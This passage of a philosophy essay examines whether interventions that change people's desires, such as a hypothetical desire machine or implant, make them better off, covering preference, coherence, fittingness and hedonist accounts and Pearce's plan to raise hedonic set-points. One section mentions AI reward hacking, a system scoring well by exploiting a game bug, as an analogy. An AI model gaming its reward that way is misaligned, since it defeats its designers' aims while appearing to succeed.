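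Adaptation is often reasonable, though. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (Bruckner, 2009) argues that many preferences other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. Bruckner uses the person's own appraisal of a preference to decide whether it is worth pursuing. A runner who injures her knee and turns to swimming may know why she switched and still think swimming worth her time. Her appraisal is informative because it could have been unfavourable. The desire machine's user approves of everything that happens, including her own operation, so her appraisal would always be favourable.

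Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, goes further, arguing that if the standard examples of adaptive preferences are a problem, it can't be because they are adaptive. The swimmer's case supports this view. Suppose another woman has loved swimming since childhood and wants to swim just as much as the injured runner does. It would be odd if an hour in the pool did her more good merely because she had never had to give up running. If Dorsey is right, the objection to the desire machine must be about what its users come to want or what they lose, not simply that their desires have adapted.

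Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be both good and bad for a person, depending on the time from which we judge it. The argument concerns transformative experiences, which change what people care about. Someone who has come to love a restricted life may now get more from it than from the wider life she once wanted. Judged from before the change, however, a different transformation that did not narrow her preferences might have been better for her. Terlazzo argues that both claims hold on all the most widely defended accounts of well-being. If so, the armchair could now be best for Ines even though the implant was a bad prospect for the climber she used to be.

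### Counting only changes to the world

One way to deny that the desire machine makes us better off is to count a satisfied preference as a benefit only when the world has changed to fit it. Zinke calls the moral version of this idea radical world-directed utilitarianism. On this view, an action is good if it maximises the satisfaction of people's actual preferences by changing the facts rather than the preferences. The desire machine changes only preferences, so it does no good, and neither does Parfit's drug.

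The rule also forbids some changes that seem plainly helpful. Zinke imagines a couple, Ann and Ben, planning a honeymoon. Ann wants to go to the mountains and Ben wants to go to the sea, but they can't afford both and are determined to travel together. No change to the world could satisfy them both, so a friend who wanted to help would try to change one person's mind. Under the rule, introducing someone to a new food that she comes to love would also not count as a benefit, because she had no desire for it beforehand.

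Another difficulty is that once the surgeon has finished, the person's actual preferences are the new ones. A utilitarian who followed the rule strictly would then have no reason to reverse the operation, even if the person had undergone it against her will.

Some philosophers hold that frustrated desires are bad for us but satisfied ones are neutral. This gives a sensible result for the drug, because the morning injections add nothing to well-being and the wish to be cured goes unmet. But the desire machine removes every frustration, so it would still make us better off on this view. The view is also very bleak, since it implies that even a life with every desire satisfied would be no better for a person than never having existed.

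### Requiring coherence with existing desires

Another option is to allow people's desires to change, but only in ways that fit with the desires they already have. Under the standards Forrester gives as examples, people should not want both a thing and its opposite, or want what they know to be impossible. They should want the means to their ends, and should not have desires they would prefer not to have. A change in desire is then rational if it brings a person closer to having desires that all fit together. The desires the desire machine would give her might fit together very well, but they would not be a natural extension of her old ones, so she should stay out of the machine.

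Forrester doubts that coherence can do this much. New observations keep people's beliefs tied to the world as they try to make them coherent, but it is not clear what could do the same for desires. Dorsey has suggested people's judgements about lives they have lived. But each person has lived only one life, and the machine's user would judge hers excellent.

Coherence can also be too strict or too lenient a test. Few adults have desires that coherently extend what they wanted at age five, but they made no mistake in growing up. The test is too lenient because someone with no desires at all is perfectly coherent, and Stalin's desire to send his enemies to Siberia fitted well with his other desires. A slower machine might also pass. If it worked as gradually as the complacency pill, each new desire might fit with those the person had the day before, and she could still end up wanting everything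 that happens.

Even if the test ruled out every version of the machine, it would show only that people ought not to enter, not that they are worse off inside. They would still have more satisfied desires there. Forrester objects to this combination for much the same reason Heathwood objected to Dorsey's verdict on Faith.

### Excluding desires formed by manipulation or pressure

A third rule gives no weight to desires that someone produced by manipulation or pressure. If a surgeon operates on Ines while she sleeps to make her want the armchair, that desire counts for nothing, however strong it is. The rule would also protect people from a company that installed a desire for its own products. But it does not exclude desires that a person openly chose to acquire, so someone who freely entered the desire machine could count all her satisfied desires as benefits.

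Treatment for depression can make a patient want to see her friends again. Seeing them surely does her good, even though she would not have wanted to without the treatment. A theorist who excluded every desire produced by a motivational intervention, whether or not the person consented, would have to exclude this one too.

The rule also has strange implications for victims of manipulation. Suppose a hypnotist secretly makes a man long to play the cello. A friend who then lends him one seems to be doing him a favour. But if his desire does not matter, the loan does not benefit him, and going without a cello for the rest of his life does not harm him. More plausibly, the hypnosis was wrong but his new desire still matters.

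It is also hard to say which influences amount to manipulation. Parents, advertisers and friends all shape what people want, often without those people noticing. Elster's and Colburn's tests help identify desires that a person did not form autonomously. But whether a desire is autonomous is a separate question from whether satisfying it would benefit the person, as the example of the man with the cello shows.

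### Weighting desires by how fitting they are

Forrester's own proposal is to consider what a desire is for. Some attitudes can be fitting or unfitting. For example, it is fitting to fear something that could harm you and to admire someone who is admirable. Forrester argues that desires work the same way because to desire something is to represent it as good. The more fitting a desire is, the more its satisfaction adds to well-being. In the simplest version, we multiply each satisfied desire's strength by its fittingness and add up the results.

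Ines would favour the mountains with a strength of 8 while living that life, and the armchair with a strength of 9 while living that one. If her desire for the mountains has a fittingness of 0.9 and her desire for the armchair has one of 0.3, multiplying strength by fittingness gives the mountains 7.2 and the armchair 2.7. The implant would no longer succeed just by making her new desire a little stronger than the old one. But these fittingness scores are invented, and raising the armchair's to 0.85 would put it ahead again, at 7.65. The proposal therefore depends heavily on how we decide what is fitting.

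In Forrester's view, the desire machine fails because it gives people so many unfitting desires. Its user wants every injustice in the world to happen, and she never wants anything to be different. These seem like bad things to want. But she also wants millions of trivial things, such as an even number of fish in the Amazon, and Forrester allows that perhaps no desire is completely unfitting. Suppose an ordinary life contains 1,000 satisfied desires of equal strength, with an average fittingness of 0.8, for a total of 800. A million trivial desires of the same strength, with a fittingness of only 0.001, would total 1,000. To be sure of ruling out the machine, Forrester would have to give trivial desires no weight or cap their total.

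The larger drawback is that fittingness is a standard beyond the person's own desires. According to Parfit, the nineteenth-century English philosopher Henry Sidgwick considered defining a person's good as what she would want if she foresaw all the consequences, but then added a similar standard, that her desires must be in harmony with reason. Parfit illustrates why someone might add this with John Rawls's example of a man who could do important work in mathematics but prefers to count blades of grass. If only his preferences matter, counting grass could be the best life for him. A theorist who disagrees must say that mathematics is more worth wanting, whatever the man thinks.

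Forrester tries to reduce this drawback by making fittingness depend partly on the individual. For example, wanting dog food is fitting for a dog but not for a person. This ties the standard more closely to the person, but it may also make the account circular again. If what is fitting for Ines depends on her abilities and temperament, an implant that changed those along with her desires could make it fitting for her to want the armchair. To prevent that, Forrester would have to say which facts about her set the standard and why an implant could not change them.

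## Should we judge by the preferences held before the change or after it?

Suppose a man spends his whole life wanting rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party, but a week before the party his taste changes and he wants easy listening instead. If satisfying desires is what benefits people, decades of wanting rock seem to outweigh one week of wanting easy listening, so his friends should play him music he no longer likes. Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, uses this example to explain why the philosopher Richard Brandt gave up the preference account. Brandt had defended a version of it in 1979, but by 1982 he thought that no version could account for changing desires.

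Counting only a person's present desires doesn't solve the problem. Someone might want to play push-pin, a simple children's game, today but want poetry on every later day of his life. Giving him push-pin permanently would not be good for him. Heathwood replies to Brandt that a desire should count only if the person gets what he wants while he wants it. On this view, the man at the party benefits from easy listening, and the other man benefits from poetry because he will want it on each day he gets it.

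The birthday case is fairly easy, because few people want a particular kind of music at a party even if they will no longer like it by then. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, recalls a brother who refused to learn to like broccoli because he would then end up eating it, and he hated it. This is a joke because his present dislike is no reason to avoid broccoli he would enjoy. Ideals are different, as Bykvist points out, because someone who wants to be honest and healthy in future usually wants this even if he becomes dishonest and lazy and no longer cares.

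Ines, the climber whose implant makes her want a life in an armchair, has an ideal of this kind. She wanted a life in the mountains even if she later stopped wanting it. If getting what she wants counted only while she wanted it, every day in the armchair would count in the implant's favour, and her old ideal would carry no weight.

### Two principles that contradict each other

Bykvist sets out such choices in a grid. Each row gives the attitudes of one self the person might become, and each column is a life those selves judge. As in the table for Ines, a positive number means the self favours that life, a negative number means it is against it, and zero means it is neutral. For simplicity, Bykvist assumes that each self keeps the same attitudes throughout its life and that all the lives are equally long. The attitudes are towards whole lives and are already free of confusion and outside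 pressure.

Bykvist gives no story for one of his grids, but it could describe Tomas, an imaginary office worker considering a drug that would make him feel warmer towards everything.

| | Life without the drug | Life with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Tomas without the drug | 0 | −2 |
| Tomas with the drug | 8 | 6 |

Each number in the bottom row is 8 higher than the one above it. The drug makes Tomas favour both lives, but he still prefers the one without it.

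The idea that a person's attitudes determine what is good for him seems to imply two principles that together lead to a contradiction. The first, World-Bound Well-Being, is that a life is good for someone exactly when he would favour it while living it. The second, Dominance, is that if someone would prefer one life to another whichever of the two he lived, the preferred life is better for him.

1. Without the drug, Tomas would be neutral about his life, so by World-Bound Well-Being that life is not good for him.
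2. With the drug, he would favour his life, so by the same principle that life is good for him.
3. A life that is not good for him can't be better for him than one that is. The life without the drug is therefore not better.
4. Without the drug, he prefers the life without it, by 0 to −2. With the drug, he still prefers the life without it, by 8 to 6.
5. By Dominance, the life without the drug is therefore better for him.
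6. So the life without the drug is both better and not better for him.

The argument depends only on the order of the numbers within each row and whether they are above zero, so it holds even if nobody can compare how strongly two different selves feel. A preference theorist has to give up one of the principles or reinterpret both.

### Rules that fail

Theorists influenced by economics would probably keep Dominance and give up World-Bound Well-Being. They would say that we can use preferences only to judge which of two lives is better, not whether a life is good. But imagine a woman with two possible lives, A and B. If she led A, she would detest both lives equally, scoring each at −20. If she led B, she would love both equally, scoring each at 20. She would never prefer either life to the other, so these theorists must call them equally good, even though she would hate living A and love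 living B.

Dominance can also produce a circular ranking of lives. Suppose someone could lead life A, B or C, and her preferences would depend on which one she led.

| Life she leads | Her order of preference |
|---|---|
| A | C, then A, then B |
| B | A, then B, then C |
| C | B, then C, then A |

She would prefer A to B whether she led A or B, so A is better than B. By the same reasoning, B is better than C, and C is better than A. Her preferences within each life are consistent, but none of the three lives is best for her, so she can't use the theory to choose among them.

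We might instead go by the preferences a person actually has. If Ines gets the implant, she will prefer the armchair, and the implant will have been good for her. If she refuses it, she will prefer the mountains, and refusing will have been right. Bykvist objects that this rule is useless to someone who is still deciding. She would have to know what she is going to do before she could know what is best, and then she would have nothing left to decide.

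The rule also has odd results for someone who would always prefer the life she isn't leading. It implies that the other life would be better for her, but would stop being better once she switched.

We could avoid this by using people's actual preferences to judge every life they might have led. But if Ines had grown up on a flat coast and come to love sailing, it would make little sense to judge that life by her actual passion for mountains. We also couldn't apply the rule to a child who was never conceived, since that child has no actual preferences, even though we can still ask which of two lives would have been better for the child.

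A more modest response is to give a separate verdict for each self. Relative to Tomas without the drug, neither life is good, and relative to Tomas with the drug, both are. These verdicts are consistent, but they only repeat what is in the grid. They don't settle whether the drug would be good for Tomas, which is what he wants to know, so Bykvist treats relative verdicts as a last resort.

Adding up the verdicts of all a person's possible selves would at least give a single answer, but there are infinitely many possible selves, and for any self that favours a life, another opposes it just as strongly. We could count only the selves that a person could really become, but then offering someone a product could change which life is better for her, even if she never used it. Suppose a teacher can stay in her town or move abroad. Whichever she did, she would score staying at 0 and moving at 20,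 so the totals for her two possible selves are 0 for staying and 40 for moving. A company then offers an implant that would make her score staying at 50 and moving at 5. Adding this third possible self brings the totals to 50 for staying and 45 for moving, so staying is now the better life.

Some philosophers would subtract something for regret. In the simplest version, we take the score a person gives her own life and subtract the amount by which she prefers the best alternative. Suppose she scores her life at 20 but can imagine a blissful one she would score at 100. We would subtract 80, and a life she strongly favours would come out at −60, even if the blissful one was never possible. Bykvist also argues that a separate penalty is unnecessary, because if regret makes her life worse, her attitude towards her life as a whole should already reflect this.

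### The diagonal rule

Bykvist's own solution is to let each self judge only the life that it leads. In the grid, these verdicts lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. The more a person would favour a life while living it, the better that life is for her. For Tomas, the score is 0 without the drug and 6 with it, so he is better off with the drug. The rule keeps World-Bound Well-Being and gives up Dominance. It also gives a stable answer, because the numbers on the diagonal are the same whichever life he leads.

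One of Pettigrew's examples shows why it makes sense to compare across selves like this. A reader is choosing between a bleak novel and a cheerful one. Whichever she picks will absorb her so much that she will be glad she didn't read the other. But the bleak novel will lower her spirits, and the cheerful one will raise them. After the bleak one, she might score it at 2 and the cheerful one at 1. After the cheerful one, she might score it at 8 and the bleak one at 5. Although she would be glad of either choice, it still seems better to finish at 8 than at 2.

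Tomas's case is harder to accept. He would rather not be on the drug, and he would still think so after taking it. If he has been listless for years, the drug may still plausibly do him good, because he would care about his life. This is less plausible if the drug just makes him think better of everything, including his own failures.

A stronger intervention would be an implant that makes people love whatever life they get. Suppose that without it, a woman would score life in a cramped flat with a dull job at 1, and life in a pleasant house with interesting work at 7. With it, she would score either life at 10. By the diagonal rule, she would be better off with the implant in the cramped flat than without it in the pleasant house. The rule also implies that once she had the implant, her home and job would make no difference to her well-being, so her landlord and employer could let her conditions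 get worse without harming her. The diagonal rule counts the implant as an improvement for the same reason that simpler preference accounts count the desire machine as one.

Bykvist acknowledges in the paper's conclusion that the theory does not cover the creation and satisfaction of new desires, or conflicts between a person's preferences at different times. The diagonal rule also applies only if the lives are equally worthwhile apart from the person's attitudes to them. These limits matter a great deal for motivational interventions, because they often create new desires.

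Someone could use the second limit to reject the implant by arguing that life in the cramped flat is less worthwhile, however much the woman loves it. But that argument would rely on a standard beyond her own preferences, like Forrester's fittingness.

### Giving earlier selves a say

Pettigrew objects that theories like this make it too easy to abandon our values. If all that matters is how well our lives fit the values we have at the time, we should give up any value as soon as we could satisfy a different one better. It would then be unclear in what sense we ever held the old one.

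Another of Pettigrew's examples is a problem for any rule that counts only what people want at the moment they get it. Chinara is thinking of writing a novel. While writing it, she will badly want to have written one but won't much value the writing itself. Once she has finished, she will no longer care about having written one. She will never get what she wants while she wants it, yet it seems rational for her to write the book.

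Pettigrew concludes that past, present and future selves should all have some say in a person's decisions. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), a plain-language summary of the theory, describes a person as a collective whose present self decides for all its members. Future selves deserve a say because they will live with the results. Past selves may deserve one if they made sacrifices that benefit the present self.

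We evaluate an option by taking a weighted average of the scores that the different selves give it. If the scores are U₁, U₂, … and the weights are α₁, α₂, …, with the weights adding up to 1, the option's overall value is α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + ….

Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. Conservation work would suit her better now, but she knows that police training tends to make people value conformity more, so she would come to like police work if she chose it.

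| | Past Aneri | Present Aneri | Future Aneri | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becomes a police officer | 3 | 3 | 10 | 5.33 |
| Becomes a conservation officer | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With equal weights, she should join the police. If she ignores her past self and gives her present self a weight of α, police work has a value of 3α + 10(1 − α) and conservation work has a value of 5. She should then join the police if α is less than 5/7, or about 71 per cent, and choose conservation if it is more.

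Pettigrew is concerned with what it is rational to choose, which is not the same as what would make Aneri better off. Voorhoeve considers a similar average as a measure of well-being, weighting each set of preferences by how long the person holds it. Suppose Paul cared about art for thirty years, and for the last ten has cared only about banking. On this measure, evening classes that revived his taste for art would improve his life, even if he now saw no value in them. This seems wrong for much the same reason that playing rock and roll at the birthday party does.

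### Who sets the weights?

Pettigrew rejects equal weights, though they may seem the fairest choice, because they can favour giving in to injustice. He calls some conclusions of this kind "monstrous". Suppose someone in an oppressive society can either campaign against it with modest success or learn to approve of it. If she campaigns, her past, present and future selves all score the result at 6. If she learns to approve, her past and present selves score the result at 2, but her future self scores it at 15. Equal weights therefore favour learning to approve, which averages 6.33, over campaigning, which averages 6.

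Ines's case shows how averaging can guard against someone who engineers preferences. If she stays in the mountains, she will score that life at 8 both now and later. If she has the implant, her present self scores the resulting life at −4 and her future self scores it at 9. If we leave out her past self, the average favors the implant only if her present self gets less than one thirteenth of the weight. That is a big improvement on the diagonal rule, which favored the implant by 9 to 8.

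But the engineer can still get a favourable verdict by making the new wish stronger. If the present and future selves have equal weight, any strength above 20 is enough. At 21, for example, the average would be 8.5. So averaging makes a favourable verdict harder to get, but it doesn't stop the intervention from changing the standard.

Pettigrew proposes giving less weight to selves whose values are further from one's present values. For example, Fernando wants to sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity, but he knows that he will oppose it by the time he retires. If his future self had a fixed weight, a strong enough wish to keep the money would outweigh his present wish to give it away. This need not happen if the weight falls as his future self's values become more extreme. The same method could protect Ines, but only if the weight fell at least as fast as the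 strength of the new wish increased. If it fell more slowly, the engineer could still outweigh her present wishes by making the new one strong enough.

This method also favours the values a person has now. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, imagines Fernanda, who now wants to spend a tenth of her pension on quirky portraits but will prefer to give it to charity when she retires. If closeness to her present values determines the weights, she should commit the money to portraits. Burri thinks it would be at least as reasonable to give her later values more weight because they are morally better. The theory allows this too, since its only strict requirement is that the weights add up to 1.

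Generous people are not always better off, so moral superiority is a strange basis for weights if the question is what would benefit Fernanda. But the more general point also applies to well-being. Suppose an intervention gives more self-respect to a woman raised to think little of herself. Her new values would be far from her old ones. A rule that discounts distant values would protect Ines from the implant, but it would also count against this woman's recovery. To treat the two cases differently, we would have to judge which values were worth keeping.

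### Comparing the feelings of different selves

An average makes sense only if all the numbers are on the same scale. As Pettigrew notes, we couldn't find the Earth's mean temperature by averaging Celsius readings from one hemisphere with Fahrenheit readings from the other.

Decision theorists usually measure how strongly a person wants something by asking what risks she would take for it. They might ask Aneri to choose between a guaranteed career and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes she can think of. The odds at which she finds the two equally attractive show where the career lies between those extremes. We can use this method to compare one self's desires with each other, but not with those of another self, because we can choose any numbers we like for the two ends of the scale.

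The verdict on Tomas's drug depends on this. The drug adds 8 to his score for each life, so the gap between the two lives stays the same. From his choices alone, we couldn't tell whether the drug had made him warmer towards both lives or left his attitudes unchanged. If his attitudes were unchanged, the bottom row would also be 0 and −2, and the diagonal rule would compare 0 with −2, so the drug would make him worse off.

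Bykvist replies that attitudes are more than choices. Favouring a life means being glad about it, seeing it in a good light or feeling motivated to bring it about, so we can often tell whether someone favours her life or is neutral about it. We also often compare the strength of different people's attitudes, as when we say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. This is enough for Tomas's case, since he would be neutral about one life and favour the other. It helps less with Ines, whose case depends on whether her new wish has a strength of 9 when her old one had a strength of 8.

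Pettigrew considers several ways to put two selves on a common scale. The simplest is to give every self's worst outcome a 0 and its best outcome a 1. But suppose a man keeps imagining worse and worse things that could happen to him. Each one becomes the new 0 and raises his scores for the outcomes between it and the best, so his score for eating a lemon ice cream keeps rising even though he doesn't want it any more than before.

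Another idea is to look for something the person values as much as she ever did. Aneri might say she likes chocolate ice cream as much as she did before joining the police. But her score for a future in which she eats it also depends on her career in that future, and she now values police work more, so that score has changed.

Pettigrew prefers to compare differences. Aneri may be able to judge that her attitude to a certain life has shifted by as much as the gap she used to see between that life and a slightly different one. Two such judgements are enough to fix the scale. This seems reasonable for gradual changes like Aneri's. After an implant, however, Ines would have to remember accurately how much she used to care about the mountains, which may be hard when she no longer feels that passion.

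### Would full information settle it?

Some preference theorists hope to avoid this problem by counting only informed or ideal preferences. Voorhoeve describes Richard Arneson's version, which counts the preferences a person would have on her own behalf if she had all the relevant facts and thought about them calmly, without mistakes, for as long as necessary. If Ines's old and new selves would agree under these conditions, we would not have to choose between them.

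The preferences held before and after the change would agree in some cases. Bykvist imagines a bachelor who wants to marry but would no longer favour being married once he was. If he knew this, he might lose interest, because he sees no point in a marriage he wouldn't favour. Most people likewise want particular music at a party only if they will still want it when the party comes.

But the bachelor might instead believe that marriage is sacred, whatever he comes to feel about it, and then learning that his feelings will change gives him no reason to give up his ideal. More generally, what someone would want with full information depends on her character, so an intervention that changes her character can also change her fully informed preferences. Heathwood likewise observes that a fully informed person can coherently change what she wants for its own sake.

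Ines's implant need not rely on any mistake. She could know everything about the implant and both lives throughout, and still want the mountains before the operation and the armchair afterwards. Full information would help with a different kind of intervention, such as an app that made people want a product by misleading them about it, because the desire might disappear once they learned the truth.

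A theorist could guarantee agreement by defining ideal preferences as those a person would have if she knew what was worthwhile and cared about nothing else. Bykvist replies that preferences would then be redundant. What was good for Ines would just be whatever was worthwhile, and she would ideally prefer it only by definition. Heathwood separately objects that satisfying a merely ideal desire need not benefit someone who doesn't actually want the thing. A fully informed version of Ines might want to go to the opera, but going wouldn't be good for the actual Ines if she sat through it wishing to leave.

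### Preferences about preferences

Higher-order preferences seem a more promising way to decide, because they are preferences about the preferences that an intervention changes. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit proposed a similar approach for major life choices. On such a view, a man deciding whether to become a father should ask whether he would rather be someone who prefers having children or someone who prefers not to.

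Voorhoeve gives a good reason to take these preferences seriously. Someone who didn't care at all what she valued would lack many of the commitments that matter most in other people's lives. A loving partner, for example, wants to share his life with someone and also wants to go on wanting this, and will make an effort to keep the desire alive. Someone who cared about her preferences only because some were easier to satisfy than others would also lack these commitments, because she would give up any cause or friendship once a more convenient one came along.

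For this reason, Voorhoeve argues that a preference account should use "extended preferences," which rank combinations of a person's circumstances and the preferences she has in them. Suppose Paul is a young man who cares about art. He might prefer being a poor artist who loves art to being a rich banker who loves banking, because he doesn't want to become someone who cares only about competing in high finance.

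But extended preferences can change too. On a scale from 0 to 1, young Paul gives 0.8 to life as a struggling artist who loves art, and 0.3 to life as a successful banker who loves banking. If he goes to business school and his values change, he will give life as a successful banker a 1. Voorhoeve assumes that nobody has manipulated or coerced Paul, and that he isn't just making the best of limited options, so we can't dismiss his new view on those grounds.

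If we judge each life by the extended preferences he would have while living it, becoming a banker is an improvement, from 0.8 to 1. But then his interest in remaining someone who loves art counts for nothing unless it leads to greater satisfaction later. Helping him keep his love of art would be worth less to him than turning him into a contented banker.

If we judge both lives by his original extended preferences, becoming a banker takes him from 0.8 to 0.3 and counts as a loss. But suppose he becomes one and somebody later offers to change him back. Judged by his original preferences, this would benefit him, although he now thinks it would be a disaster. The longer he lives as a banker, the stranger it seems to judge his life by preferences he no longer holds.

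Pettigrew notes that higher-order preferences often change along with the preferences they are about, as Paul's do. Appealing to preferences one level higher doesn't help for long, because those can change too, and most people have none more than two or three levels up.

It is also unclear why a higher-order preference should override an ordinary one that conflicts with it. Someone who loves television talent shows might wish he preferred Handel. He might also dislike this wish because he thinks it is snobbish. He could resolve the conflict by learning to love Handel or by accepting his current tastes, and the mere fact that one preference is about another doesn't settle which he should do.

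Higher-order preferences are most useful when the intervention doesn't change them. One of Pettigrew's characters, Giang, values seriousness in everything but would like to be a little more frivolous. If spending time with a light-hearted friend made him more frivolous, and he was still glad to be less serious, we would have some evidence that the change was good for him. Unlike Ines, who had no wish to change before her operation, Giang already wanted to change, so the friend can't have produced his wish.

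Voorhoeve concludes that we should look for a measure of well-being that doesn't rely on satisfying preferences, and suggests a list of things that people with very different values can recognise as important, such as health, leisure, friendship and success in one's main projects. The list would also include conditions that help people keep or develop the values they want to have, so Ines would lose something important if the implant overrode her attempt to remain a climber. Such a list can't fully respect each person's own view of her life, but Voorhoeve argues that no preference account can either if people's extended preferences can change.

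Voorhoeve thinks a preference account still works for one kind of person, the hedonist, who ranks her possible lives by pleasure. Suppose she plans to celebrate her birthday at a fish restaurant but comes to prefer steak before the day arrives. We can compare all four combinations of meal and taste, such as eating fish with a taste for steak, by how much pleasure each would give her, because she would use that test both before and after her taste changed. Ines never ranked her possible lives by pleasure, so we would need some other reason to judge her implant that way.

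## Does judging by pleasure alone avoid the circle?

If pleasure is a feeling whose amount does not depend on what a person wants, then judging by pleasure alone avoids the circle. An implant that made Ines want the armchair without making her days more pleasant would do her no good by this standard, however badly she wanted to sit there. But if the implant also made her days more pleasant, a hedonist would have to call it an improvement, even though she lost the life she loved.

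### A measure that wanting does not change

Suppose an average day in the mountains gives Ines 5 units of pleasure, and an average day in the armchair after the implant gives her 3. A hedonist will say that the implant makes her worse off by 2 units a day. If the engineer doubles the strength of her new wish without changing how her days feel, the difference is still 2 units. Under Bykvist's diagonal rule, the engineer could reverse the verdict just by making the wish stronger.

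A stronger wish might affect her pleasure indirectly, because people often enjoy getting what they want. If it raised her enjoyment of the armchair from 3 to 6, the hedonist would say she was better off by 1. The engineer would then have made her better off by the hedonist's standard without changing that standard.

A fixed measure is useful only if it measures the right thing. Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, argues that nothing can benefit or harm a person unless it affects what her experiences are like. If success could benefit someone without affecting her experiences, it is hard to see why she would have to be alive to benefit. But success after death seems to do people no good. Vincent van Gogh and Emily Dickinson despaired because almost nobody appreciated their work, and their enormous later fame did not make their lives any less unfortunate.

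A preference theorist can explain these cases too. Heathwood counts a desire only while the person has it, so on his view Dickinson's fame came too late to benefit her. Bramble's argument therefore works best against theories that count desires regardless of when they are satisfied.

### Raising the baseline

The philosopher David Pearce has argued since 1995 that people should use biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life. *Wirehead Hedonism versus Paradise Engineering* (Pearce, 2026), an update of a 1999 essay, distinguishes this plan from "wireheading", the direct stimulation of the brain's reward system. Pearce wants to raise people's hedonic set-point, the mood they tend to return to after good and bad events. They return to it partly because the brain adapts to persistent stimulation, for example by reducing the number of receptors that respond to it. Pearce therefore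 thinks a lasting change would have to be genetic, and regards drugs and electrodes as stopgaps.

Pearce also wants people to keep responding to events. In an interview, *The Hedonistic Imperative* (Pearce and Joy, 2025), he calls for life based on "information-sensitive gradients of bliss". Suppose a woman's mood ranges from −5 on her worst days to 5 on her best. Direct stimulation might hold it at 10 whatever happened, so a fire in her kitchen would feel no worse than a holiday. Raising her set-point by 10 would instead give her a range from 5 to 15. The fire would still feel much worse than the holiday, although neither would feel bad.

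This would be a large gain by the hedonist's measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person's baseline mood, together with small departures from it, matters most to how pleasant her life is overall. The plan also looks safer than Ines's implant. If every event felt better by the same amount, the woman could keep preferring the same things in the same order. Her preferences before and after would then agree, so even a preference theorist would face no circle.

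In the interview, Pearce encourages this hope by saying that a higher set-point need not change anyone's values, relationships or preferences. But he then calls this "the homely story I tell a conservative audience" and predicts that the change will transform life beyond our imagination. He also says that present-day humans should be "reprogrammed or retired". Someone could design a more cheerful life that left preferences alone, but Pearce doesn't expect the full programme to do so.

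Pearce writes as an advocate, and some of his scientific claims go further than the evidence. He describes the rats that pressed levers for brain stimulation as "urgently miserable". Berridge's experiments suggest that such rats may not have been enjoying themselves, but not that they were miserable. Pearce also says that GLP-1 drugs reduce wanting while leaving liking largely intact, but we can't conclude this from the fact that patients eat less.

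His genetic argument has a similar gap. Pearce cites twin studies that attribute 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in long-term well-being to genes. Even if those figures are right, they describe differences between existing people, not the effects of editing the genes involved. Pearce acknowledges that thousands of genetic variants contribute, each with a small effect. He also points to naturally very cheerful people who live full lives, such as Jo Cameron. These cases show that a high baseline is compatible with ordinary thought and motivation in some people, but not that it would be in everyone. Pearce himself wants researchers to study such people for hidden drawbacks.

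### Does a raised baseline game a proxy?

Some critics compare Pearce's plan to reward hacking in AI, in which a system learns to score well without doing what its designers wanted. For example, a program might exploit a bug in a video game instead of playing properly. The critics argue that good feelings are normally a sign that a person is flourishing, and that raising her baseline would produce the sign without the flourishing.

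Pearce replies that reward hacking exploits a gap between what designers want and the score they use to measure it. He sees no such gap in human beings, because no designer chose pleasure as a rough measure of our flourishing, and our feelings are our own evaluation of how we are doing. He adds that the plan would leave people's friendships and achievements in place. We don't accuse a doctor who cures malaria of producing a mere proxy for flourishing, though health is only part of a good life.

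The comparison with malaria is fair, but the rest of the reply creates a problem for the fixed measure. Suppose a man is unhappy because his marriage is failing, and a treatment raises his baseline until he feels fine. If his feelings matter because they are his evaluation of his life, the treatment has made that evaluation more favourable without changing the marriage. The same complaint applies to Ines's sincere testimony that she is glad of her implant. A hedonist would do better to say that feeling fine is good in itself, whether or not it accurately evaluates anything.

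Pearce does accept that one kind of genetic change would resemble reward hacking. It would increase liking and eliminate wanting, leaving a creature that felt good but had no motivation to do anything. He intends his plan to avoid this by preserving people's motivation.

A hedonist would find it hard to explain what would be wrong with such a life. The creature couldn't look after itself, but suppose people fed it and its pleasure never faded. The hedonist could say only that an active life might contain even more pleasure. Pearce can say less, because he describes himself as a negative utilitarian, for whom preventing suffering comes first and happiness only breaks ties, and the creature would not suffer. If we still think something has gone wrong, we probably care about motivation for more than the pleasure it brings.

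### Feelings that are good, or feelings that we want?

Hedonists disagree about what makes an experience pleasant. On a felt-quality theory, an experience is pleasant because of how it feels. This fits how most people explain their likes and dislikes. We hate headaches because they hurt, and the reverse explanation would be odd.

On a desire-based theory, an experience is a pleasure because the person having it wants it for its own sake at the time. The main argument for this view is that pleasures seem to have no feeling in common. The philosopher Fred Feldman compares the warm, drowsy pleasure of sunbathing with the invigorating pleasure of a cold beer on a hot day. If the two feel nothing alike, perhaps they are both pleasures only because people want them.

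The circle returns on this theory. Bramble points out that a neutral feeling could become pleasant just because the person came to want it. An engineer could therefore give Ines more pleasure by making her want the sensation of sitting in an armchair, even if the sensation stayed the same.

| What the implant does to Ines | Felt-quality theory | Desire-based theory |
|---|---|---|
| Makes her want a life in the armchair, but not the sensations of sitting | No extra pleasure | No extra pleasure |
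| Makes her want the sensations for their own sake, though they feel the same | No extra pleasure | More pleasure |
| Makes the sensations feel good, though she does not want them | More pleasure | No extra pleasure |
| Makes the sensations feel good and makes her want them | More pleasure | More pleasure |

If stronger wants also make pleasures greater, the engineer can again choose the verdict by choosing how strong a want is. Heathwood, who holds a theory of this kind, accepts that hedonism and the preference account are then nearly equivalent.

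In *The Dilemma for Attitude Theories of Pleasure*, Pallies and Dietz give a separate reason to doubt the desire-based theory. They imagine Amy, who has a wonderful day at an amusement park, and Twin Amy, whose conscious experience is exactly the same, including the rush of the rollercoasters and the taste of the food. Suppose that wanting an experience is just a tendency to try to continue it, and that Twin Amy lacks this tendency. The theory then implies that Amy's day is full of pleasure and Twin Amy's contains none. If Twin Amy instead tends to try to end each experience, the theory implies that her day is miserable, though it feels no different from Amy's.

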